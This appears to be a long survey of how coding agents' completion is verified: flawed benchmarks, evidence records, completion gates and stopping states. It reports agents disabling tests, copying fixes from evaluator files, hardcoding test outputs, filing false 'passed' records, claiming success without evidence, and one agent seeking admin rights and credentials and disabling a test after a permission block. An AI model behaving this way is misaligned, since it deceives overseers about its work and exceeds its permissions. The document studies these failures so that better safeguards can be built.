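Rerunning the same deterministic test adds no evidence, because the same 708 patches pass again. Repetition helps only if the result can vary. Le and colleagues ran each crashing input ten times because some bugs depend on timing and appear in only some runs.

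The 30% in this example also depends on how the agent works. If the agent keeps revising a patch until the test passes, more of its wrong patches will pass. If 90% of wrong patches passed, a pass would raise the chance that the patch is right only from 60% to 62%.

### Tests that let bad work through

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, each with an input that triggered the bug. After an agent patched a bug, they ran that input, the project's existing tests, and the tests the maintainers had written for the real fix. The agent did not see the maintainers' tests. The table gives the percentage of patches that passed each check.

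| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests | Maintainers' tests for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

Of the 112 patches with Opus 4.7, 101 stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' tests. Judged by those tests, 44 of the 112 were wrong, and knowing that a patch stops the crash raises the chance that it is right only from 61% to 67%. The existing tests were weaker still, since at least 38 of the 44 wrong patches passed them, while 33 stopped the crash. Some of the 44 may have been acceptable, however, because maintainers can write tests that are stricter than the bug report requires.

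A near-perfect score on crash tests can be misleading. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, another set of security repairs. The paper warns that a patch may suppress only the crash used in the test, and that the model may have memorized the published fix.

Human reviewers also reject many patches that pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

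Even after METR adjusted for that baseline, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style or project conventions, which these tests do not cover, and others were because the patch did not solve the issue or broke other code. The result is better evidence about the tests than about current agents, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most recent model, and had no chance to respond to feedback.

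An agent can also pass most of the tests while the task is far from finished. In *SWE-CoWork*, Xuan (2026) placed agents in a simulated company, where they had to gather requirements from workplace records and 26 colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7 and GPT-6 Astra completed 8, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*.

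Simple arithmetic can explain much of this difference. An agent with a 63% chance of meeting each of five separate requirements would meet all five about 10% of the time. When Xuan supplied all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed by GPT-6 Astra and another model rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

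### Tests that reject good work

A test can also fail correct work. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark whose tasks come from real changes to software projects. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a patch must pass both fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) state in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people verified every task.

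OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* nevertheless estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed them and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

Many of these flaws cause tests to reject good work. Some tests require a particular implementation that the task description does not mention. Some descriptions omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, or point the model towards the wrong behavior. But OpenAI's total also includes tests that check too little and so pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

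The 30% is therefore the share of flawed tasks, and the share of correct patches that the tests reject is unknown. Models can also pass flawed tasks. OpenAI reports a best pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are flawed, the best model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones.

METR found fewer wrongful rejections in SWE-bench Verified. When maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, they found valid patches for only 1 of the 27 issues involved. The sample is small, and the benchmark's creators had screened out tests that would reject valid patches.

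The software that runs the tests can also reject good work. In one case described by Le and colleagues, an agent correctly fixed a web framework and updated a test for the fix. The maintainers had changed the same part of the same test file, so the edits conflicted when the evaluation software tried to insert the maintainers' version. The software recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before inserting the maintainers' versions. They also recommend reporting such conflicts as evaluation errors, separately from failed tests.

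### Tests the agent can change

An agent with write access to a test can disable it, as some agents in Transluce's study did, or change the expected answer. A runtime can prevent this by storing protected tests where the agent cannot write to them and copying them into place before the final run. The agent can still write its own tests, but those don't replace the protected ones.

Some tests also need to be hidden from the agent. In an early version of Le and colleagues' setup, the agent had full administrator rights and could open the folder containing the evaluator's files. It found a configuration file that pointed to the real fix, and its edits then matched that fix exactly. Le and colleagues now give the agent and the evaluator separate folders. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) similarly keeps its private tests and grading data outside the agent's workspace.

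Answers can also leak from outside the test folder. One agent found the published fix through a web search within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's history and found a change that contained the solution. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have searched the history too. For a user who only wants the bug fixed, copying a good published fix is often the best outcome, but it invalidates a test of whether the agent can repair bugs on its own.

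### Tests the agent can see

An agent can fit its work to visible tests without changing them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and a set of tests that covered its features one at a time. The researchers held back other tests, which combined the same features in ways the specification required. They then calculated the difference between the two pass rates:

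Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test is the pass rate on the held-out ones.

The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognized each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

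Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program controlling the run kept the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. A completion gate that chose between candidates by that score would make the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", but deliberate cheating was rare in their runs. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't use columns from the code that joined tables. A large Δ therefore shows that the visible tests overstate the quality of the work, but not why.

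Adding harder tests to the visible set gave mixed results. In the database task, Δ fell from 35 to 9 percentage points when the agent could see tests that combined features, but in the compiler task it rose by 25 points. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other agents, also found that the coding agents fitted their work to the visible cases.

Held-out tests are also finite, so passing them doesn't prove that the program meets its whole specification. If a runtime shows the agent each held-out failure and lets it try again, the agent can begin to fit its work to those tests, and passing them becomes weaker evidence. The runtime would then need another unseen set for the final decision.

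### Tests the agent wrote

When an agent writes both the code and the test, a misreading of the task can affect both. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) notes that the test then confirms the misreading instead of exposing it. Agents in that benchmark typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote web page layout software that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered the layout of such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

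A separate reviewer who writes new tests from the specification may avoid the same misreading, especially if they write the tests before seeing the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis found that tests written after seeing faulty code detect fewer faults than tests written independently.

Another remedy is to require a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) illustrates the need with a bug in how dates appear in different languages. An agent changes the code and writes a test that checks that the output is a string. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the broken code, which returned a string in the wrong format.

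Xu and Wu recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran during 643 attempts to repair bugs. They replayed each check on the original code and on the developer's fix. The table covers the 2,548 checks that passed on the agent's patch and gave a usable result on the other two versions.

| Original code | Developer's fix | What the pass on the agent's patch shows | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch changed the faulty behavior in a way that also fits the real fix | 1,007 |
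| Fails | Fails | The patch changed something, but the check would reject the real fix | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | The patch did not break what the check covers | 1,141 |
| Passes | Fails | The patch kept behavior that the real fix changes | 30 |

The checks in the last two rows, 46.0% of the total, could not distinguish the patched code from the broken code. In 23.8% of the runs without intervention, the agent submitted a patch with no passing evidence other than such checks.

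In a further experiment, the agent was told after each pass whether the same check also passed on the original code. With this feedback, 13.6% of runs ended with only uninformative passes, compared with 21.4% when the agent received a general reminder to consider what its check covered. Replaying the checks added a median of 11 seconds per run. The feedback had no detectable effect on how many bugs the agent fixed, which was about 66% in every group. It is therefore mainly useful to a runtime for deciding which patches to accept. Adding the quality of the evidence to a statistical model of repair success raised the model's score from 0.52 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

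A runtime rarely has the developer's fix, so it can't tell which of the table's first two rows a check belongs in. More than a quarter of the checks that failed before the patch and passed after it would have rejected the developer's fix. A test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that exists only in the new patch. Xu and Wu left such cases out of the comparison, and a runtime should record why a test failed so that it can exclude them too.

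Teams that build benchmarks have the real fix for each task, so they can check the tests against it. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the company's own code. Each task's tests must fail without the real fix and pass with it.

### What ran, what it covers and what it settles

A fix can fail to meet the original request even when a protected test fails before it and passes afterwards. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between what a check executed, what behavior its result covers, and which requirement it satisfies. Gao's evidence format ties each result to a hash of the tested code and records the check, the phase it reached, the operation involved and the event that made it pass.

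An agent's own code can prevent a test from running, even if the test files are protected. In the web framework Django, one agent added an undefined name to a function that the test runner also used during startup. The runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, yet the agent reported a fix. Gao records this outcome as UNKNOWN, because a crash before the tests begin doesn't show whether the requested behavior works. When Gao used the original function for startup only, both tests ran and failed.

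The reverse error is also possible. In another of Gao's cases, a helper program for coding agents could report "all tests clean" on a computer that lacked the program needed to run the tests.

A test may run but cover too little. One agent fixed how Django sorted records by their main identifier, and all six final checks passed, but its edit had also deleted a line that Django needed to sort by related records. The project's existing tests for that feature detect the mistake, so the runtime could have caught it by running more of the test suite.

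Another Django repair shows how a relevant test can pass for the wrong reason. Programs often hold output in memory, and calling flush() sends it on immediately. The bug was that calling flush() on Django's output wrapper did nothing. The official test writes text, calls flush(), writes more text, and checks whether anything flushed the underlying output.

The model Qwen3-Coder made the wrapper flush after every write. This passes the test, but calling flush() still does nothing. The change also causes an error with output objects that lack a flush method, which worked before. Devstral Small 2, another open model, fixed flush() itself.

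| Version | Official test | Calling flush() works | Output without a flush method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Official fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen's patch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Devstral's patch | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The official test fails on the original code and passes on the official fix and on both patches, so a fail-first rule would accept Qwen's patch. Gao exposed the problem using a test that clears the record of earlier flushes after the first write, then calls flush() and checks whether that call has any effect.

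Gao chose these cases to explain how checks can mislead, and most of the repairs came from small open models, so the cases can't show how often such errors occur. In several of them, ordinary tests would also have revealed the fault.

Agents can also overstate what a correct result means. In a separate experiment, Gao gave two models records from 16 checks and asked them to interpret the results. All 122 pass-or-fail verdicts they gave were correct, but of the 128 responses requested, 16 misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the check supported. For Qwen's Django patch, an accurate report would list the official test as passed and the request for a working flush() as still open.

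## Evidence a runtime can require before it accepts completion

A passing check supports one claim, but a task usually involves several, so something has to decide when all of them have enough support. In the basic agent loop, the agent decides this by ending its turn. A runtime can instead require the agent to propose completion, and a completion gate outside the agent's control then accepts the proposal or sends it back.

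### Who may declare the work finished

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a runtime in which a worker agent that considers its task finished files a claim, with supporting references and a note of any missing evidence. A verifier then checks the claim. It can read the work but not change it, so it cannot repair the work and then approve its own repair. The verifier tests eleven conditions, including that the worker declared the task done rather than partly done, that the evidence reaches a set minimum, and that the facts behind the claim are up to date. The runtime does not accept the task as complete if any condition fails or if verification never ran.

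In Nguyen and Tran's records, 1,791 of 1,800 verification events (99.5%) ended in success. They warn against reading this as a success rate for tasks. It counts the gate's own decisions, so a gate that approved everything would score 100%. Of the 1,801 records, 1,762 came from one high-volume source, and only 17 events came from production. They also ran a second checker that could not block anything, and kept it advisory because only 2 of its 518 "blocked" verdicts were right.

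Dividing the job achieves little if the agent can write the evidence. During the development of *Nidus* (2026), a system for AI-assisted engineering, an agent filed records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The system now accepts evidence only from an actual test run. In general, the agent should specify only which claim to check, and the runtime should record the result.

### Evidence records and the closure rule

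An evidence record is a stored entry that ties one claim to the check that supports it. Pang and colleagues, who run the coding agents behind MewDesign, define it as:

e = ⟨claim, artifact, version, verifier, result, timestamp⟩

A record might state that the claim "the unit tests pass" holds for the payment service at commit B, according to the test server, with the result "pass" at 14:05. The runtime may close a task only under this rule:

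close(G) ⇒ ∀q ∈ E_req, ∃e ∈ E(G) : e.claim = q ∧ e.version = H(G) ∧ e.result = pass

Here G is the current state of the work, E_req is the list of required claims, E(G) is the set of stored records, and H(G) is the current version of the code. Every required claim needs a passing record for the current version. A missing record blocks completion just as a failed one does. The runtime cannot close the task until the rule is met, but it does not have to close it then, so a person can still hold the work back.

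Deployment shows why the list needs several claims, because each observation supports one of them and leaves something else open:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | This version passes those tests | The deployed program may come from another version |
| The build succeeds | This version produces a program that can be deployed | Nobody has deployed it |
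| The server accepts the deployment request | The server received the request | The old version may still be running |
| The running program's identity matches the build | The new version is running | It may be returning errors |
| The health check passes | The service responds | A feature may not work for users |
| A user-visible test passes | That feature works on the live service | Other features may not |

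These records are useful only together. The old version was probably healthy too, so a passing health check is not evidence that the new version is healthy unless the runtime has also confirmed which version responded to the check.

MewDesign made these checks mandatory after a server accepted a deployment request before the running program had changed. In one later release, the runtime recorded that the intended version was running and had not restarted, that its public port responded, that the examined logs contained no blocking errors, and that two end-to-end tests had passed.

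Pang and colleagues also want the evidence to come from a different system than the one that started the action. The identity of the running program meets this requirement, but the deployment tool's reply does not. The evidence does not have to come from a separate person or model.

### How a new commit voids earlier evidence

The same release was verified at 14:16. At 14:59, a review led to a new commit. The earlier records named the old commit, so the closure rule no longer accepted them, and the test approval lapsed too. At 15:56, the reviewing agent found passing test results for an earlier state of the work, and it stopped instead of reusing them.

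Requiring an exact match means that even a one-line change can require a full set of new checks. This workflow also required exact wording in people's approvals. Someone approved the plan at 05:59, but the message contained extra text and did not count, so the work waited until someone sent the exact phrase at 08:03.

A commit identifier does not capture everything that can make evidence out of date. Koch also ties evidence to a fixed version of the policy and requires that evidence to stay current with declared dependencies. An update to an outside library could then void a test result even if nobody had edited the project's own code.

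A live service's health can change while its version stays the same. The closure rule as written has no time limit, so last week's health check would still satisfy it if nobody had changed the code. A runtime can use the timestamp in the record to enforce a maximum age for claims about service health.

The evidence that this system works is thin. The audit covers 50 records from 26 work items at one company, over three days in July 2026. Five pull requests reached the stage where the runtime locks the version for testing; three went on to a verified test release and two stopped. The voided evidence comes from a single episode. The audit did not compare the system with another way of working. All the authors work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer carried out the audit on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

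A program compares the commits, but some prohibitions are weaker controls because they exist only as written instructions to the agents. A new commit can also arrive between the check and the write that depends on it. The audit therefore shows that agents can work under such a rule, but not how often the rule catches stale evidence or how hard it is to bypass.

### Completion contracts

The closure rule does not specify when to check the outside world, which matters when a service takes time to act. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) addresses this with a completion contract. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a file to site B and confirm that it arrived. Before the agent starts, an operator fills in a template with the condition to check, the start time and deadline, the component responsible for meeting the condition, and what to do if it fails. The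 condition, which the agent does not write, is called the completion predicate. In this example, it is that the file at site B has the expected number of bytes.

An ordinary program outside the agent's session then reads the state of the service at regular intervals until the deadline. It has read-only access, and its readings never enter the agent's context. It returns one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** an observation made by the deadline satisfied the predicate.
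- **Violated:** the program could read the service, but no observation satisfied the predicate in time.
- **NotDetermined:** the program could not get enough readable evidence to decide.

A failed reading never counts as success. If the file arrives after the deadline, the verdict on that attempt stays Violated. A later attempt can succeed, but the record still shows that the agent missed the original deadline.

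### Five ways to decide whether a file arrived

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the contract on a live data service that joins independently run storage sites. Seven models each tried to copy a file eight times, for a total of 56 trials without an injected fault. The deadline was 30 seconds, and the observer checked every three seconds. The file arrived in time in 33 of the 56 trials.

The researchers then applied four common acceptance policies to the same records. The first accepts the agent's report. The second accepts unless a call fails or the service raises a health alarm. In the third, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the transcript and judges whether the task is complete. The fourth reads the service's state once, when the agent reports. They repeated the comparison with a 35-second delay added to the transfer, so that no file could arrive in time, and with a task that required deleting a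 file from every site.

| Policy | Copying: false passes (of 23) | Copying: false alarms (of 33) | Delayed copying: false passes (of 56) | Deletion: false passes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and health alarms | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Model reads the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The fifth policy, observation until the deadline, has no errors because the researchers used it to decide which trials had succeeded. The table therefore measures how far the other policies differ from it.

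In 20 of the 21 false passes for copying, the agent had read something from the service before reporting. Six agents saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five mistook a successfully submitted transfer job for an arrived file, and four read the total size of the parent folder. In another five cases, the file arrived too late. Most of these agents needed to read the right value and act on it, so an instruction to check the result would not have been enough.

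The transcript judge avoided false passes by accepting very little. It failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful copies, four of them because the researchers' software could not parse its output. In the deletion task, it accepted none of the 56 attempts, though 40 had succeeded. A transcript contains only what the agent chose to look at, so a cautious judge often lacks the evidence to approve correct work.

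A gate that checked the state once made one error in 56 copying trials but passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions. A single reading can catch a service partway through a change, and a policy that works for copying may fail for deletion, so testing a gate on only one task can be misleading.

The 30-second deadline explains only a few of the failures, because in 19 of the 23 failed copies the agent had never requested a valid transfer. The deadline still has to suit the service, since all 56 trials would have failed with a ten-second limit.

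### What happened when the gate was on

In a new set of 112 copying trials, half of them with the delay, the runtime released the agent's report only after a Fulfilled verdict. It accepted 109 completions and ended the other three trials as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 3.4%. The runtime also accepted completion in all 50 deletion trials, and no later observation contradicted any of them.

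Much of this depended on recovery. Of the 56 trials without the delay, 29 failed at first and succeeded on a later attempt or check. The runtime chose its response based on evidence of the cause. Some agents had given the target site's display name when the service needed an internal identifier, so the service accepted the call but moved nothing. The runtime restarted these agents with the correct identifier. When a valid transfer was already under way, the runtime waited and checked again. A runtime that only waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 trials, because waiting does not help when the agent has not made the necessary request.

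Misdiagnosing the cause can waste time, but it cannot cause bad work to be accepted, because every recovery attempt has to satisfy the predicate again. Recovery ended after three cycles or two minutes.

The gate raised spending by 5% to 17% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models whose bills could be separated. These figures exclude the cost of the storage service.

The zero contradictions show that the gate applied its condition correctly. The later observations tested the same condition, so they could not detect a copy with the right number of bytes but the wrong contents. The study also covers only one service and two kinds of task, and none of its agents tried to deceive the observer.

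Giving the agent the contract also helps, but does not replace the gate. In a separate comparison, telling agents the exact target, condition and deadline reduced missed deadlines from 23 to 8 in 56 trials. The informed agents still reported completion in six of those eight cases.

### Checking every requirement of a larger task

Checking that a file was copied takes one condition, but a longer task may need dozens, and an agent can lose track of them. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates desktop software and keeps a list of requirements, each marked pending, verified or invalidated. Only the verifier, and not the parts of the system that plan and act, can change these marks. It can also withdraw an earlier approval if a later action has undone the work.

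In one task, the agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It declared the task done with 8 cells filled. An auditor rechecked all the required cells and kept the task open, then accepted completion later, when all 21 cities were present. A baseline agent without this audit left many cells blank, pasted a search query into one, and ran out of steps. Each lookup can be correct while the spreadsheet is still unfinished, so the check has to cover the whole table.

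Wu and colleagues tested StructAgent's verifier on 354 runs, using a benchmark's own checker to determine whether each task had been completed. The verifier is a model that can also use ordinary programs to inspect files, cells and web addresses. It recognized 81% of the completed tasks, compared with 67% for a version that saw only screenshots. Its combined accuracy score implies that more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. Wu and colleagues also audited 83 failed runs and traced 30% of the failures mainly to the verifier.

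Some tasks end in an answer instead of a changed file or service. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, requires the agent to submit a certificate for such answers. For every required value, the certificate lists the stored tool results that support it and the calculation that produced it. A program confirms that those results exist, came from successful calls, and cover the right subject and dates, then repeats the calculation. If an agent reported March sales from February's rows, for example, the dates would not match and the run would continue.

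Liu started runs from a point where the agent still lacked evidence it could obtain. Agents stopped too early in none of 66 such runs with the certificate, in 40 with an existing stopping controller, and in 18 with a model that read the full record. That model also prevented the agent from stopping in 21 of 66 runs where the evidence was complete. The certificate did not reduce the number of properly supported answers, which agents gave in 97 of 132 runs with the certificate and 92 with the controller. It added about 4,650 tokens per run, which cost roughly a quarter of a cent.

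These tasks were synthetic, and Liu designed most of the faults to match known completion requirements, so the certificate had an advantage. Three kinds of fault that were not in the original design produced no early stops in 18 runs. Like a signed tool receipt, the certificate does not show that the recorded results are true.

### What enforcement adds, and what it can cost

A gate usually comes with extra checks, so an improvement might come from the checks rather than from blocking. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects. Its runtime lets work move to a stage such as "tested" or "ready to merge" only when fresh evidence, tied to the current state of the source code, satisfies the gate for that stage.

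In trials with injected faults, work sometimes passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Out of 1,800 trials for each setup, this happened in 31 with a simple loop that had a comparable computing budget, 14 with a reviewer but no enforcement, and 2 with the gate, which required the agent to satisfy the review. Adding a reviewer thus removed about half of the failures, and enforcing the review removed most of the rest. The failure was rare even with the simple loop, so the full improvement was 1.6 percentage points. The experiment used 24 tasks and one family of models.

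Gates can also keep correct work from being accepted. *LoopSkill* ties each step to a matching set of identities, including those of the task, the code, the report and the reviewer's assignment. In its evaluation, three set-ups had 30 minutes for each of 20 software repairs. An ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20, an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of the 19 that could be scored, and LoopSkill solved 7 of 19. None of LoopSkill's 19 workflows reached final acceptance, including the seven with correct repairs.

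The researchers shortened this study after seeing interim results, and the difference between LoopSkill and the reviewed agent could be due to chance, but the missing acceptances are harder to dismiss. The researchers conclude that ordinary code should produce the records the protocol requires and leave the repair to the model. Orzechowski and colleagues' gate already works this way, because the observer collects the evidence for the agent. That may be part of why its agents nearly always finished, although copying a file is also much easier than repairing software.

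### Stopping without success

A gate that can refuse completion needs some other way for a run to end, or the agent will keep trying forever. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends a spending limit, a detector for lack of progress, and named end states in which an error never counts as success. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define five such states:

- **DONE:** the gate accepted the work.
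- **HALT:** the budget ran out before the gate accepted it.
- **PAUSE:** the run is waiting for a person's approval.
- **KILLED:** someone used the stop switch.
- **ERROR:** the gate could not judge the work.

Only DONE is evidence that the work is good. HALT and ERROR call for different responses, because HALT suggests a problem with the work and ERROR suggests a problem with the checking. The two can be hard to tell apart when a check fails because a file is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues settle this before the run by listing the files that belong to the gate, such as its code and reference data, which the agent may not edit. If one of those files is missing, the gate returns ERROR. If the agent's own file is missing or unreadable, the gate returns HALT, because the agent was responsible for producing it.

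Budgets need some care when a later step can send work back to an earlier one. Let m_v be the number of attempts allowed for step v, and R the number of times the whole run may send work back. Because each return restores the attempt budgets, the most attempts the run can make is:

(R + 1) × Σ m_v

With three steps of four attempts each and two returns, the limit is 36 attempts, which a user can calculate before the run starts. The limit on returns, R, has to apply to the whole run, because if each step had its own allowance, two steps could keep sending work back to each other without end. The design also sets aside part of the spending limit so a run that reaches the limit can still write a handoff note.

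Orzechowski and colleagues' "unverified" ending has the same purpose. It differs from the verdict NotDetermined, which means that the observer could not read enough evidence in one attempt. A task ends as unverified when the runtime has used up its recovery attempts without a Fulfilled verdict. Only one of their three unverified copying tasks had ended with NotDetermined. An unverified task may have succeeded, so the next person should check its state before repeating the work.

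Agents often keep working after they have seen enough to know that they cannot succeed alone. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blocked software repairs that agents could normally complete, using faults such as a read-only folder. They marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know what the fault required, on average after seven or eight steps. When only outside help could remove the block, 98.6% of runs reached that point, but about a third still used up their 80 steps.

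In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash lacked permission to edit a source folder. By the fifth step, it had seen the refusal, the folder's owner, and a failed attempt to change the permissions. It then tried to gain administrator rights and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and ran out of steps. Across eight models and 19,371 runs, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

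Giving agents a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Unsafe requests after the point of sufficient evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool also led to a few unnecessary requests for help on tasks where a retry would have worked. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. With a runtime monitor that recognized the signs of a block and prompted the agent to review its remaining work, the share of that model's tasks that succeeded once someone had fixed the environment rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

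A request for help is only useful if the next person can continue the work. The agents almost always stated what was blocking them and what help they needed, but 35.7% of their requests only partly described the agent's own progress and checks. A runtime can supply some of the missing information by attaching its evidence records, which already list the claims that passed and those still open.

Sometimes an agent can do the work but can't check it. For example, it may be able to write a sound repair even if the test files are unreadable. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the right response is then to save the repair and finish with the field "verified" set to false. In *Goal-Autopilot*, Deng (2026) argues for measuring an unattended agent's final claims separately from its ability. By that measure, an agent that labels an untested repair as unverified does better than one that submits the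 same repair as tested.

### A gate guarantees only its predicate

The main objection to completion gates is that someone still has to write a predicate that captures the goal. A runtime can easily check that "the file at site B has 4,096 bytes", but people often give agents goals like "the report is persuasive", which are hard to check. A gate may then test something easier than the goal, and people may trust the result more than they should.

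*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts wildfires. An agent produced two candidate formulas, which scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference too small to mean anything. In the northern forests, where fires are common, the first formula lowered the regional score by 0.086 and the second by 0.004. A gate that chose the best overall score would have picked the first formula despite its failure there, but a monitor outside the agent looked at the regional results and chose the second. The paper presents this as a single clear case, so it does not show how often overall scores mislead.

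Gates can also contain mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue of 69 agent loops by damaging the work in known ways. They found 47 gates that had passed review but accepted the work even when the thing to be checked was absent, so an agent could satisfy them by deleting its work. One gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it never examined citations to any other source.

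After the repairs, none of 209 damaged versions got through the gates. However, the same collection of damaged versions had guided the repairs, so this result mostly showed that the repairs covered the known defects. When the gates were left unchanged and tested with new kinds of damage, 23.3% of the damaged versions got through. To measure a gate's reliability, a developer therefore has to test it with errors that nobody used to improve it.

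A predicate does not have to capture the whole goal to be useful. Even if it checks only a necessary condition, and so cannot prove that the work is good, it can prove that the work is unfinished. For example, if the file at site B has zero bytes, the copy has failed, whatever else the user wanted. Agents reported 21 of 23 failed copies as complete, so requiring a non-empty file would have stopped many false reports.

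Many vague goals also have parts that a program can check. For a persuasive report, a runtime can confirm that the cited sources exist, the figures match the data and no section is missing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that requirements in their catalogue that sounded like matters of judgement could usually be reduced to such checks. They chose which loops to build for the catalogue, so the share of requirements that can be checked this way may be lower in the tasks that users bring. A person or a model has to judge the parts that a program can't check.

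A person or a model still has to write the predicate. Orzechowski and colleagues ran a small test in which a model reconstructed the correct contract for all 112 requests, but those requests came from the study's own two templates. They treat free-form requests as a separate problem. A model that misreads a request could write a predicate that confirms the misreading, as an agent's own tests can, so their design has an operator confirm the contract before work begins.

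The authority problem comes partly from wording. If the runtime reports "complete", the user may assume that someone has checked the file's contents. If it reports "the byte count at site B matched at 14:05; contents not checked", the user knows what the gate tested and can decide whether to open the file.

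## Self-checks, separate reviewers and model judges

When no program can check a whole task, or nobody has written the check, developers often rely on a model to judge the work. That model may be the agent itself or a critic, which is a separate model that checks the agent's work and returns its findings.

### Seventeen ways to add checking

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested 17 ways of making an agent's work undergo more checking. They used seven coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. The designs form four layers:

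- **Initial instructions** (two designs) tell the agent at the start to run what it builds, read the output and fix any faults.
- **Reminders** (three designs) repeat this during the work, either every few turns or after each edit.
- **Completion gates** (eight designs) act when the agent tries to finish, or in some designs shortly before its time runs out. Some ask it to recheck its work. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete.
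- **Independent review** (four designs) gives the work to a critic with a fresh context. The critic can run the program but may not change it. If it objects, the agent gets its findings and one chance to revise.

The researchers also created VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a game or an animated 3D scene. Human raters compared each result with one from the same model without the added checking, and did not know which was which. The table shows percentage-point changes in tasks solved, cost relative to the ordinary agent, and the share of visual comparisons won minus the share lost.

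| Layer | Terminal-Bench: gain | Terminal-Bench: cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain | SWE-bench Verified: cost | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | −3.2 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | −3.2 |
| Gates that ask for a recheck | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13× (one design) | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20× (one design) | +2.7 |
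| Gates that reject the work | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× | Not tested |
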